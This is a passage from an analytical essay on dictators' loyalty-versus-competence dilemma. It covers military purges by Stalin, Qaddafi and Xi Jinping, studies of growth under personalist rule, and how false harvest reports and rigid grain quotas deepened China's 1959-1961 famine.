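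Muammar Qaddafi used several of these methods. After fellow officers attempted a coup in 1975, he stopped selecting officers on professional grounds and put members of his tribe, and later his family, in sensitive posts. In the 1980s he armed "revolutionary committees" and built up overlapping paramilitary units as a counterweight to the army. His army fought badly in Chad, but he survived further coup attempts in 1980 and 1993 and stayed in power until 2011, when an uprising backed by foreign air power overthrew him.

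Stalin's purge of the Soviet officer corps is the best-known case. In June 1937 he had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the country's leading military thinker, and seven other senior commanders shot immediately after a secret trial. Three of the five marshals died in the purge. The army dismissed about 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938 and had reinstated roughly a third of them by 1940. Historians disagree about whether Stalin believed his own charge of conspiracy. They also disagree about how much the purge contributed to the Red Army's poor performance in the next few years, because the army was growing so fast that it would have been short of experienced officers anyway.

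The purge did seem to protect Stalin. When German armies broke through in June 1941, he withdrew to his country house, and several members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, visited him there. One of them, Anastas Mikoyan, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin looked as if he expected them to arrest him, but they had come to ask him to lead a new defence committee. Mikoyan wrote long afterwards and had reasons to embellish, but nobody disputes that Stalin's colleagues left him in charge when his misjudgement was most obvious. They had learned from the years of terror not to act against him.

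Stalin later reversed part of the policy. Konstantin Rokossovsky, whom the secret police had imprisoned in 1937, was free by 1940 and commanded armies at Stalingrad. As the war went on, Stalin gave able generals more freedom because he needed their competence against a foreign enemy, despite the risk they posed to him. After the war, he sent the most famous of them, Georgy Zhukov, to a minor command in Odessa.

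### The purge of China's generals

Xi Jinping's removal of China's top generals is the largest current example. On 28 August 2026, China removed Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command of its armed forces, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, from the state Central Military Commission. That left two active members out of seven, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Communist Party's leaders expelled both generals from the party on 21 September. The official statement, in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), accused them of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes in return for promotions. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that the party's Central Committee confirmed the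 purges in late October and promoted the remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo. His career has been in discipline and personnel work, not in commanding troops.

The purge goes far below the commission. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and 65 more who were absent from meetings they should have attended. Some of those 65 may turn out to be ill or merely under investigation. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or were promoted to that rank later, 41 are in one of these two groups.

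Xi's aim is harder to determine. Of the 35 full generals whose promotions he had personally approved since 2020, 29 had been purged or were missing. If he chose them for loyalty, he either judged it badly or changed his mind, which fits the model's assumption that a ruler cannot see what an adviser would gain by betrayal. But the corruption charges may also be partly true. Lin and colleagues mention bribery in buying equipment for the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays from the Washington think tank CSIS, the political scientist Taylor Fravel argues that the depth of the purge suggests dissatisfaction with the generals' performance was a major motive. Removing officers for incompetence would be the opposite of what Egorov and Sonin's second proposition predicts.

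The early effects on the army are mixed. China's military activity in the region increased in 2025, and Lin and colleagues found no sign that daily operations had suffered much. Larger operations seem to have been harder. In 2024 the army began big exercises around Taiwan within four days of an event that angered Beijing. In 2025 it took 19 days in April and 12 in December, although the delays could have had political causes. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to 6. Refilling the posts will be slow because officers must typically serve three to five years at one grade before promotion. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (August 2026) reported that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts.

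Experts disagree about the longer term. In the CSIS collection, Joel Wuthnow expects the next generation of commanders to be better educated and more technically skilled than those they replace. The analyst John Culver cites a precedent from 1989 to 1992, when a struggle over the army's role in the Tiananmen crackdown led to the replacement of six of the seven regional commanders. The officers who rose afterwards later modernised the army.

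Even so, skilled officers may be afraid to speak. Thomas Christensen, another contributor, notes that if the generals fell partly because they voiced realistic doubts about Xi's target of being ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027, their successors will have a strong incentive to send him only good news. Wuthnow also worries that new generals will be less able to push back if Xi becomes over-optimistic. Egorov and Sonin's model omits this problem because its advisers lie only to help a rival, whereas a loyal and competent general might keep quiet about a bad plan to keep his job.

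### Tests of the trade-off

Egorov and Sonin cite several studies as evidence that the trade-off between loyalty and competence exists outside their model. The studies look at whom rulers appoint, because nobody can directly observe how tempted an adviser was to betray the ruler. Mai Hassan's *The Strategic Shuffle* (2017) uses records of about 8,000 local security appointments in Kenya in the 1990s. Officers from the president's ethnic group tended to go to districts where elections were close, and officers from opposition groups tended to stay out of them. This is good evidence that the president placed officers by expected loyalty, but weaker evidence that he gave up competence to do so, since an officer's ethnic group doesn't indicate ability.

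Daniel Mattingly's *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2024) comes closer to testing the trade-off, using data on appointments in the Chinese army. Leaders tended to promote officers with personal ties to them when the main threat was domestic, and more able officers when it was foreign. Stalin's treatment of his generals before, during and after the Second World War follows the same pattern. Mattingly's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a threat from the effects of other changes in the same years.

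In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), a historical study of Mao's last years, Victor Shih argues that Mao replaced strong colleagues with people who had little experience or compromised pasts, because they could not have ruled without him. Mao kept power until he died in 1976. Within weeks, his colleagues arrested several of the people he had promoted, including his wife. In this case, weak subordinates made the ruler secure but left the succession in a poor state. The difference matters when estimating how long a tyranny will last.

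Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, used the career histories of provincial leaders to study who reached the top. Good economic performance improved a leader's chance of promotion more if he had a personal connection to someone in the national leadership. They suggest that national leaders trusted connected officials and so could promote able ones without fear. If they are right, rulers look for loyalty first and then for ability among the loyal, and a ruler with enough connections may not have to give up much ability.

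Constrained leaders also have to weigh loyalty against ability. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader whose power is not under threat and who chooses between a loyal adviser with poor information and an expert with different political aims. The expert tells the truth when a lie would push the decision too far past what the expert wants. Suppose the expert wants a decision 0.1 higher than the leader does. If a lie raises the decision by 0.3, it ends up 0.2 above the expert's ideal, which is worse for the expert than telling the truth and ending up 0.1 below. If a lie raises it by only 0.15, it ends up 0.05 above, so the expert does better by lying.

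Adding a second adviser reduces each one's influence and can lead the expert to lie. Migrow and colleagues find that the leader should then dismiss the loyal adviser to keep the expert honest, and should choose the loyal one instead only if the expert's aims are very different from the leader's. They also cite research showing that American presidents put loyalty ahead of experience when filling posts in the departments they care about most. Dictators are therefore not the only leaders who make bad appointments, but for a dictator, choosing the wrong expert can be fatal.

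### Able people in safe places

Some dictators have found ways to employ able people safely, such as hiring more than one adviser. In an extension of their model, Egorov and Sonin give the ruler two advisers, and a lie benefits them only if both tell it. Each therefore needs a bigger reward to take the risk, so the ruler can choose abler advisers than he could with only one. Rulers with more at stake still choose less able advisers. The extension also assumes that the advisers act independently, but advisers who socialize with each other might not.

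Rulers can also rely on experts who have no following of their own. *Loyal but Powerless* (Prokopenko, 2026) describes Russia's ruling elite as a community of managers rather than a political class, facing neither competition nor public accountability. Such people may be very good at running a bank or a ministry and still be of little use to a rival. But they may not advise against a war, because people with no power of their own are poorly placed to object.

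Francisco Franco's Spain is the best counterexample. In 1957, almost twenty years after winning the civil war, Franco brought economists and lawyers into his cabinet as the country was running out of foreign currency. Their stabilisation plan of 1959 devalued the peseta, cut public spending and opened Spain to foreign trade and investment. Franco disliked much of it but let them go ahead, and Spain then had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world for more than a decade.

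Egorov and Sonin mention the case in a footnote and say it is consistent with their theory, because repression had fallen sharply before the reforms. But their model does not allow for this explanation, because a ruler who has executed rivals keeps that reputation for life, and Franco's courts had executed tens of thousands of people. If lower repression did make him feel secure enough to hire able ministers, then reputations must fade, and a ruler can escape the cycle.

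Franco may have felt safe appointing the new ministers because they depended on him as much as he depended on them. They had no army or mass party behind them, and the older factions of the regime distrusted them. Their policies rescued the economy from a crisis that his earlier policies had caused, and he remained dictator until he died in 1975.

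## How much worse rule by one person performs

Spain recovered because Franco gave way to abler ministers, and a more stubborn dictator might have let the economy sink. The first premise of the self-destruction argument is that unconstrained rulers make worse errors. If that is true, countries under one-person rule should usually do worse than countries whose dictators answer to a party or an army. Economic growth is the easiest measure to compare, because most governments have published figures for decades.

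*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. In the January 2026 revision, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones, a category that includes rule by a small elite. After fifty years, an economy growing at 1.37% is about 37% smaller than it would have been at 2.31%.

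### Testing the gap

These averages do not show that one-person rule causes slow growth, because personalist dictators may be more common in countries that were already doing badly. Blattman and colleagues therefore looked at how each country's income changed when its type of government changed. In simplified form, their equation is

income = a·A + p·P + (weighted income in the last four years) + country effect + year effect + error

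Income is the logarithm of GDP per person. A is 1 in any autocracy and 0 in a democracy, and P is 1 only in a personalist autocracy. The number a therefore measures the gap between democracies and institutionalised autocracies, and p measures the further gap between institutionalised and personalist ones. The country effect accounts for fixed traits such as geography, and the year effect accounts for worldwide booms and slumps. The equation includes past income because coups often follow recessions. Without it, the estimates would attribute to new dictators the slumps that helped bring them to power.

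p measures the effect of personalist rule only if nothing outside the equation influences both the type of government and later income. Economists call this assumption sequential exogeneity. Suppose an enemy army gathers on the border, a frightened elite hands all power to one general, and the war then wrecks the economy. Because income had not yet fallen when the general took over, p would include the war's damage as an effect of personalist rule. An oil discovery could cause the opposite error if the revenue both made a ruler independent of the party and funded several years of fast growth.

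Researchers disagree about which countries are autocracies, and far more about which autocracies are personalist. Blattman and colleagues repeated their tests with eight codings of autocracy, six measures of personalism and eight GDP series. Autocracies as a whole did clearly worse than democracies under five of the eight codings. When Blattman and colleagues separated the two kinds of autocracy, the gap between democracies and institutionalised autocracies was never distinguishable from zero. Their estimates of p, the difference between personalist and institutionalised autocracies, varied with the measure:

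| What the measure looks at | Difference in income in the first year | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler's offices and freedom from party and army | −0.99% | Yes |
| The same, with a second coding of autocracy | −1.10% | Yes |
| Whether any branch of government can veto policy | −0.86% | Yes |
| Researchers' classification of the whole regime | −0.64% | No |
| Ruler's hold on the party and security forces | +0.12% | No |
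| Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.06% | No |
| Legal checks, such as courts and auditors | +0.23% | No |

The penalty appears under only two of the six measures in the main GDP series. In most of the other series, the researchers' classification also gives a penalty, though usually a statistically weak one. Under the measure of legal checks, personalist autocracies did significantly better than institutionalised ones in three of the series. The measures hardly agree, and most of the correlations between them are around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Mao's China counts as personalist under some measures and institutionalised under others.

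Blattman and colleagues therefore claim only that if autocracies have a growth penalty, it is in the personalist ones. Their clearest results also rest on fewer than 200 changes between democracy, institutionalised autocracy and personalist autocracy, and only 77 of these were between the two kinds of autocracy.

Personalist rule might do harm only at its most extreme. Such a threshold could explain some of the disagreement in the table, because most of the measures split autocracies into two large groups. Suppose only the most personalist 9% of autocracies suffer, and lose two points of growth a year. If researchers label the top half personalist, fewer than one in five of that group are suffering, and the measured penalty is about 0.36 points. Blattman and colleagues also tried treating personalism as a continuous scale, but that would not reveal a threshold either if the equation assumes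 that each step up the scale does equal harm.

Such a threshold would fit the first premise fairly well, since the premise concerns rulers whom nobody can overrule. It would also mean that a dictator could gather a great deal of power before the economy suffered, so the dictator's colleagues might have no warning until they could no longer act on it. But if only a few countries lay beyond the threshold, it would be hard to tell the effect of extreme personalism from those countries' particular misfortunes.

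*The Political U* (2026) estimates, from data on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, that hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, have lower incomes than both full democracies and full autocracies. If personalist rulers tend to run hybrid regimes, the penalty might come from that mixture rather than from personalist rule. Blattman and colleagues tested for this by separating hybrid from full autocracies, and the two measures that had shown a penalty still showed one.

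### Where the shortfall comes from

Blattman and colleagues then looked for ways personalist rule might slow growth. With the measure based on the ruler's offices and independence, private investment fell by about 4% in the first year of personalist rule compared with institutionalised autocracy, while public investment did not change. Productivity fell by a little over 1%, and the chance of riots in a given year rose by about nine percentage points. With the measure based on vetoes, the differences were in other outcomes. Fewer children went to school, more children died, the state raised less tax and civil war was more likely.

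They found no consistent difference in inflation crises, openness to trade or market reform. This counts against the first premise, because a badly advised ruler's blunders should show up in decisions like these. A simpler explanation for low private investment is that a ruler who can seize any factory cannot convincingly promise not to, so people build fewer factories. The ruler need not have made a mistake, and better advice would not solve the problem.

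Gehlbach gave much the same explanation in a 2025 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, saying that a government's ability to make credible commitments matters most for growth. His co-author Christopher Blattman put more weight on "one person's whims", which make policy unpredictable. Both explanations fit the investment figures, but only Blattman's has much to do with error.

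### What a ruler's death does to growth

Researchers have also studied how much individual rulers matter. Comparing growth before and after a change of leader is misleading, because rulers often lose office in bad times and their successors get credit for the recovery. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. A heart attack can come in a boom or a slump, so the timing of the change has nothing to do with the economy.

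They found 105 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, since an assassination may reflect trouble in the country. Of the rest, who died of illness or in accidents, they kept the 57 with enough data. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, ignoring the year of the death.

Growth changes between any two five-year periods, so they had to work out how much change to expect from luck. Write σ for the typical year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points in these countries. If leaders made no difference, the variance of the change would be 2σ²/5, which gives typical swings of about 3.8 points. If leaders do differ, by a typical amount θ, the variance rises by 2θ². The ratio of the actual variance to the variance from luck alone is then

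J = 1 + 5θ²/σ².

Jones and Olken estimated J at 1.31, which makes θ about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth. For autocrats, J was 1.62 and θ about 2.1 points. Democratic leaders' deaths had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where no party or legislature constrained the ruler.

Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. But such improvements were not typical. Across all 57 deaths, growth changed by an average of −0.1 points. The average change was +0.4 points after autocrats' deaths and −0.5 after democratic leaders' deaths, a difference small enough to be chance. Some autocrats were much better for growth than their successors and others were much worse, so their effects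 roughly cancelled out in the average.

Jones and Olken's result is therefore evidence that autocrats vary widely, not that they are worse on average. For example, Jones and Olken found that inflation changed markedly after autocrats died, while Blattman and colleagues found no more inflation crises under personalist rule than under other governments. Both findings can hold if one dictator prints money and the next stops, leaving the average unchanged.

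The wide variation among autocrats is in doubt. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, report that when other researchers repeated the Jones and Olken test with the next release of the same growth data, the result reversed, and democratic leaders were the ones who mattered. The test relies on only 57 leader deaths, 22 of them in democracies, so a few revised figures can change the result.

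Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to measure each leader's contribution with a method economists use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher with one outstanding class may have been lucky, so the method gives the teacher credit for only part of the result, and for less of it when scores vary a lot or the teacher has taught few classes.

They estimated that the quality of leaders varies by about 1.35 points of growth outside established democracies and 1.04 points inside them, a difference that could be chance. Year-to-year noise is larger, at 5.0 points outside established democracies and 2.6 inside them. Over six years in office, about the average, luck alone would move an autocrat's growth record by 5.0/√6, or about 2 points. If we ignore lasting differences between countries, we should attribute only about 30% of an unusually good or bad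 record to an autocrat, and about half to a democratic leader.

Easterly and Pennings could distinguish a leader's effect on growth from zero for only 44 of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years. Sixteen of the 44 led established democracies, a larger share than among all 646. Deng Xiaoping was not among the 44, because China's growth was very erratic and was also high under most other Chinese leaders. In the published version of *Leader value added* (*Journal of Development Economics*, 2025), Easterly and Pennings concluded that leaders outside democracies are "not much more likely" than democratic ones to stand out as good or bad for growth.

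These results don't rule out a large effect of dictators on growth, since noisy figures can hide a real effect. They also cover autocracies of every kind, along with countries that later became democracies, so they are a weak test of personalist rule. But they do weaken the case for judging a ruler's ability by economic growth. Rizio and Skali (2020) studied rulers from 1858 to 2010 and found autocrats with above-average growth no more often than would be expected by chance.

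### Slow growth and catastrophe

The self-destruction argument depends on disasters that end regimes, and low average growth is not such a disaster. An economy growing at 1.37% a year still nearly doubles in fifty years. Its people are poorer than they might have been, but most are richer than their grandparents were, and a ruler can stay in power for a long time under those conditions.

Where personalist rule slows growth, it seems to do so steadily rather than through a few terrible years. When Blattman and colleagues removed the 21 cases in which an economy had grown or shrunk by at least 30% in a year, their main estimate stayed at about 1%.

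Greater variation in growth raises the risk of a severe contraction far more than a lower average does. Suppose growth followed a bell curve with the democratic average of 2.4% and a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The economy would shrink by 10% or more about once in a million years. With the 2.31% average of institutionalised autocracies and the 5.0-point standard deviation of countries outside the established democracies, this would happen once in 145 years. Lowering the average to 1.37%, the figure for personalist regimes, makes it once in 87 years. Real economies, including democracies, have more extreme years than a bell curve predicts, so these numbers only show the relative size of the two effects.

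Blattman and colleagues found a much wider spread in growth in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. That supports the general argument against dictatorship more than the first premise, that a party or an army able to overrule the ruler should reduce the danger. Much of the spread may also have little to do with rulers, since poor countries that depend on one or two exports have volatile economies whoever governs them. Growth figures also don't measure other things that matter, such as a ruler's record in starting wars, or show whether a collapse removes the ruler who caused it.

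### What false figures hide

All these estimates depend on official statistics, which dictators have reasons to falsify. Easterly and Pennings cite a study that compared growth figures with satellite images of night-time lights and found that autocracies systematically overstate growth. If personalist rulers added a percentage point a year to their figures and other governments reported honestly, true growth under personalist rule would be 0.37%, and the gap with institutionalised autocracies would be about twice as wide as reported. If both kinds of autocracy exaggerated equally, the reported gap between them would be accurate, but both would look too good compared with democracies. Blattman and colleagues also used night-time lights to check growth figures and found no consistent sign that personalist regimes misreport more than others.

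False growth figures can also make rulers seem to matter more or less than they do. Suppose growth is really 3%, a dictator reports 5%, and an honest successor reports 3%. Under Jones and Olken's method, this would count as a two-point fall caused by the change of leader. A dictator who hides a bad year makes reported growth smoother than actual growth, so rulers seem to matter less. Easterly and Pennings found that the list of leaders who stood out often changed when they switched to other growth data.

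The records cover the worst years least well. Easterly and Pennings dropped cases in which income per person rose or fell by more than 40% in a year, and note that data sets differ dramatically for Iraq in the Gulf War and Rwanda in 1994. They left out Liberia, which had too many extreme years, and Myanmar, whose recorded income tripled in 1970. Blattman and colleagues' data begin in 1960, and their equation uses income from the four previous years, so the first year it can explain is 1964, after China's famine had ended.

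## The Great Leap Forward

The deadliest famine in recorded history struck the Chinese countryside between 1959 and 1961, during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths, most of them in rural areas.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely because researchers have to subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway, and they disagree about how many there would have been. The historian Frank Dikötter, who estimates 45 million famine deaths, assumes a normal rate of 10 deaths a year per thousand people. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, considers this implausibly low, since the rate was probably about 25 just after the revolution of 1949. Assuming a higher normal rate would reduce the number of deaths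 attributed to the famine. Specialist demographers had put the toll at between 18 and 32.5 million.

### Targets that nobody questioned

Mao wanted rapid industrialisation before he had the power to impose it. In 1956 Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, who helped run economic planning, argued for a slower pace. In 1957 Mao invited people to criticise the Communist Party, and many complained about repression and the haste of socialist reform. In June the Party began punishing the critics. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the Party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", and that between 37% and 48% of the victims in one set of about 10,000 records were government employees. Criticising the state's grain purchases was a main ground for the label, so the officials who knew most about the food supply learned not to discuss it.

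In November 1957 Mao declared that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how he then attacked Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun at a series of conferences until they confessed to excessive caution. Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, while enthusiasts such as Ke Qingshi were promoted.

This change gives a rough test of the premise that unconstrained rulers make worse errors. Mao had much the same ambitions in 1956 as in 1958, but in 1956 his colleagues could still resist them. The comparison is imperfect because most of the leadership did not want to resist. According to *The Great Famine*, a popular history on Bevin Alexander's website, Zhou, Chen and the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, were the only top leaders who opposed the Leap. Liu Shaoqi, Mao's deputy, supported it wholeheartedly.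 The party might therefore have backed the Leap even if it had been able to outvote Mao.

In 1958 the Party merged collective farms into large communes, where people ate in communal kitchens and earned nothing extra for working harder. The state had already banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left the fields between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel.

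Local officials then competed to report miraculous harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province announced a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, roughly 60 times the average on Chinese farms today. Shandong province reported 50 million tonnes of grain for the year but had harvested about 12 million. Jilin, the most accurate of the 22 provinces with records, overstated its harvest by 13%.

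Leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was exaggeration. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, allowed for it when he told Mao that the national harvest was probably 425 million tonnes and at worst 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million tonnes, so even Tan's worst case was nearly double the real figure.

Leaders who believed they had too much grain made decisions that reduced the supply. Mao proposed sowing less land to rest the soil, and the area under grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. China also exported more grain in 1959 than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

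### Lushan and the harvest of 1959

*Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) shows that in late autumn 1958 Mao condemned officials for causing epidemics and starvation by working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognised that pressure from the campaign against rightists was a major cause of this behaviour. He demanded better treatment for the peasants but would not abandon the Leap.

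In July 1959 the Party's leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan, where Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a letter criticising the radicalism of the Leap and the false reports of high yields. Fan and colleagues point out that the letter did not mention famine, while Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only top leader known to have raised the danger of one. Both accounts could be right if Peng raised the danger in conversation. Mao took the criticism as an attack, removed Peng from his post and began an even harsher campaign against rightists, which lasted into the spring of 1960. He also revived the policies he had condemned in 1958. Other leaders argued that any fall in harvests must be due to slack enforcement of collective farming.

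The state collected grain in October and November, so in July it still had time to lower the quotas. Instead, state purchases rose by about 14% that year while the harvest fell by 15%. Officials who had boasted of record yields now had to deliver the grain. Like the advisers in Putkaradze's model, they could not correct their lies without admitting to them. Many of them accused farmers of hiding grain, searched their homes and denied them rations.

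The communal kitchens ran out of food in early 1960. *Tombstone*, a review in the London Review of Books, recounts that villagers ate unripe crops from the fields and that most of those who tried to flee to the cities met militiamen on the roads. Young children and old people were the most likely to die. Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4.1 million people in 1959 and 10.1 million in 1960.

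China had food that could have saved many of them. By Meng and colleagues' figures, an average villager needed about 190 kilograms of grain a year to do heavy work or grow up healthy. The 4.2 million tonnes that China exported in 1959 would have met that need for about 22 million people. State granaries still held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960, enough for about 87 million, although the cities partly depended on those stocks.

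### Why productive provinces starved

Meng and colleagues calculated that in 1959, after the state had taken its share, the countryside had about 2,330 calories of food per person per day. They estimated that an average villager needed about 800 calories to stay alive and 1,870 for heavy work and healthy growth. If villagers had shared the grain evenly, there would have been no severe famine.

The grain was very unevenly distributed, and provinces that produced more per head had higher death rates during the famine. A province one standard deviation more productive than another had a death rate about half a standard deviation higher. In ordinary years, death rates had no clear connection with grain production.

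False statistics could create this pattern if officials in the worst-hit provinces had exaggerated output the most. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these had related to harvests in other years. The pattern remained, and it also appeared among counties, where they judged the famine's severity by how few people born around that time were still alive in the 1990 census.

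Their explanation is that the state's grain purchases were progressive and inflexible. The state took a larger share from productive regions, and it fixed each region's quota in advance and collected the same amount even if the harvest failed.

In Meng and colleagues' example, two rural regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of grain. Region A normally grows 250 tonnes and region B 170, but one year in five both harvests fall by a fifth. The government sets quotas that would give all three places the same amount on average.

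| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Failed harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| State takes or gives, every year | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat after a failure | 94 | 107 | 134 |

After the failure, region A grows far more grain than region B but has less to eat. Region A has lost 50 tonnes and region B has lost 34, but region A's quota has not changed. The two regions together have 201 tonnes, just above the 200 they need, yet people in region A starve.

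A government that adjusted the quotas after the harvest could give each region 112 tonnes, and nobody would starve. If the quotas were inflexible but not progressive, the poorer region would starve instead. Suppose the state always took a third of each region's expected harvest, which is 80 tonnes from A and 54 from B. After a failure, A would keep 120 tonnes and B only 82. The productive region goes hungry only if the quotas are both inflexible and progressive.

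To test the explanation, Meng and colleagues used harvests from at least two years earlier to estimate how much the government would have expected each province to grow. Death rates were close to normal where the harvest met the expectation and rose as the shortfall grew. They attribute 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths to this mechanism, leaving more than half to other causes.

Other researchers dispute parts of this account. In He and Wu's county data, the average villager kept less than 165 kilograms of grain a year during the famine, a ration they call barely enough to prevent hunger. It provides about 1,600 calories a day, twice what Meng and colleagues think a person needs to survive. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how little people can live on and partly about the grain figures, since Meng and colleagues' estimate for 1959 works out at about 237 kilograms. Ó Gráda finds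 that the famine was worst in the poorest regions, which need not contradict Meng and colleagues, because a province could grow plenty of grain per head and still be poor if it had little industry.

A more serious objection is that the quotas were not always inflexible. After the floods of 1954, Beijing cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent it 450,000 tonnes from elsewhere. Fan and colleagues found that in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse harvests tended to have lower quotas. They conclude that the system could adjust but failed to do so in those two years because Beijing did not know how bad the harvests were.

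Meng and colleagues think Beijing had a reason to prefer fixed quotas. Village leaders often understated their harvests to keep more grain, but they would gain nothing by doing so if the quota stayed the same. On this view, inflexible quotas were a way of coping with the dictator's dilemma, but they also left the state unable to respond when the harvest really did fail.

### What officials stood to gain

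Beijing encouraged the false reports by setting impossible goals. From 1958 it gave most counties a grain yield target based on their location. Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, used the boundaries between target areas to measure the effect. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar soil and weather, so if deaths jump at a boundary, the higher target is the likely cause. Liu and Zhou found that a target one standard deviation higher led to excessive grain purchases and 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960, compared with a normal death rate of 10 to 13 per thousand. This estimate would be misleading if something else that affected the famine also changed at the boundaries.

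Fear made officials more eager to meet such targets. Researchers He and Wu collected the number of people purged as rightists in about 1,400 counties. They compared counties at the 25th percentile, with 55 victims, to counties at the 75th, with 226. In the counties with more victims, the chance of excessive grain collection was 11 percentage points higher, and the famine death rate was about 28 per thousand instead of 26. Officials there were also slightly more likely to announce record yields in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy, had no such effect.

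The purge may have been harsher in places that were already different, so He and Wu also compared counties on either side of a 1940s civil war front line. Counties that the Communists captured later had more purge victims in 1957 and 1958 and more deaths in 1960. In this comparison, doubling the number of victims raises the death rate by about 38%, compared with about 4% in their main analysis. Both estimates indicate that purges increased deaths, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The front-line comparison also assumes that late capture affected the famine only through the purge, although it probably left those counties with different officials too.

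Ambition may have mattered as much as fear, but the evidence for it is weaker. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) argued that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the Party's Central Committee took more grain because they hoped for promotion. It estimated that political rank explained about 17% of the excess death rate. The American Political Science Review, which published the article, later warned that errors in it make the core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared leaders ranked just above and just below the cut-off for full membership and again found that rank affected how much grain they took.

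### What Mao knew

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what Beijing knew from its actions. The central government decided how much grain to move out of each province, and from 1958 provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages. In 1959, provincial officials sold back about 0.15 tonnes more than usual for each tonne that their province's harvest fell below its earlier average, so they evidently knew about the shortage. In 1954, Beijing had reduced its demands on the worst-hit provinces by about 0.28 tonnes for each tonne lost, but this time it did not reduce them until 1961.

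This test assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known. If Mao knew that people were starving and kept taking the grain anyway, the figures would look the same. Fan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that ignoring the deaths would have been politically suicidal, because peasants were the Party's main supporters and famines had helped to bring down several Chinese dynasties. But Mao stayed in power after millions of peasants died, and he might have expected to.

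Frank Dikötter argues that Mao knew the state was taking too much grain. In *Key Arguments*, on his website, he calls it largely a myth that this happened by mistake, and says the claim is at most partly true of autumn 1958. He relies heavily on the minutes of a meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, at which Mao ordered the Party to collect up to a third of the grain. Mao also said it was better to "let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill.

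O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, calls these words irrefutable proof that Mao condoned mass starvation. Their meaning is less certain in context, because Mao had just said that distributing resources evenly would ruin the Leap. Some historians read the starving people as a metaphor for industrial projects, half of which Mao wanted to drop so that the others could have enough materials. The order to collect a third of the grain was real, but Mao could also have given it because he thought the harvest was twice its true size.

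Historians also disagree about what other archival evidence shows. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, argues that the failure of the Leap was quickly evident and that leaders deliberately ignored it. Ó Gráda thinks that even Dikötter's narrative can support the view that Beijing took a long time to grasp the scale of the catastrophe. Local decisions may also have mattered more than either side allows. Bramall, in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, agrees that the zeal of the Party's leaders contributed significantly to the deaths, but finds that death rates varied almost at random between the province's counties, which orders from Beijing alone would not explain.

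Distinguishing the kinds of error behind each decision resolves part of the dispute. One kind came from facts nobody knew, such as the true national total for the harvest, since a full count took more than a year and the purges had removed many statisticians. This kind mattered least, because villagers and local officials could see the food running out.

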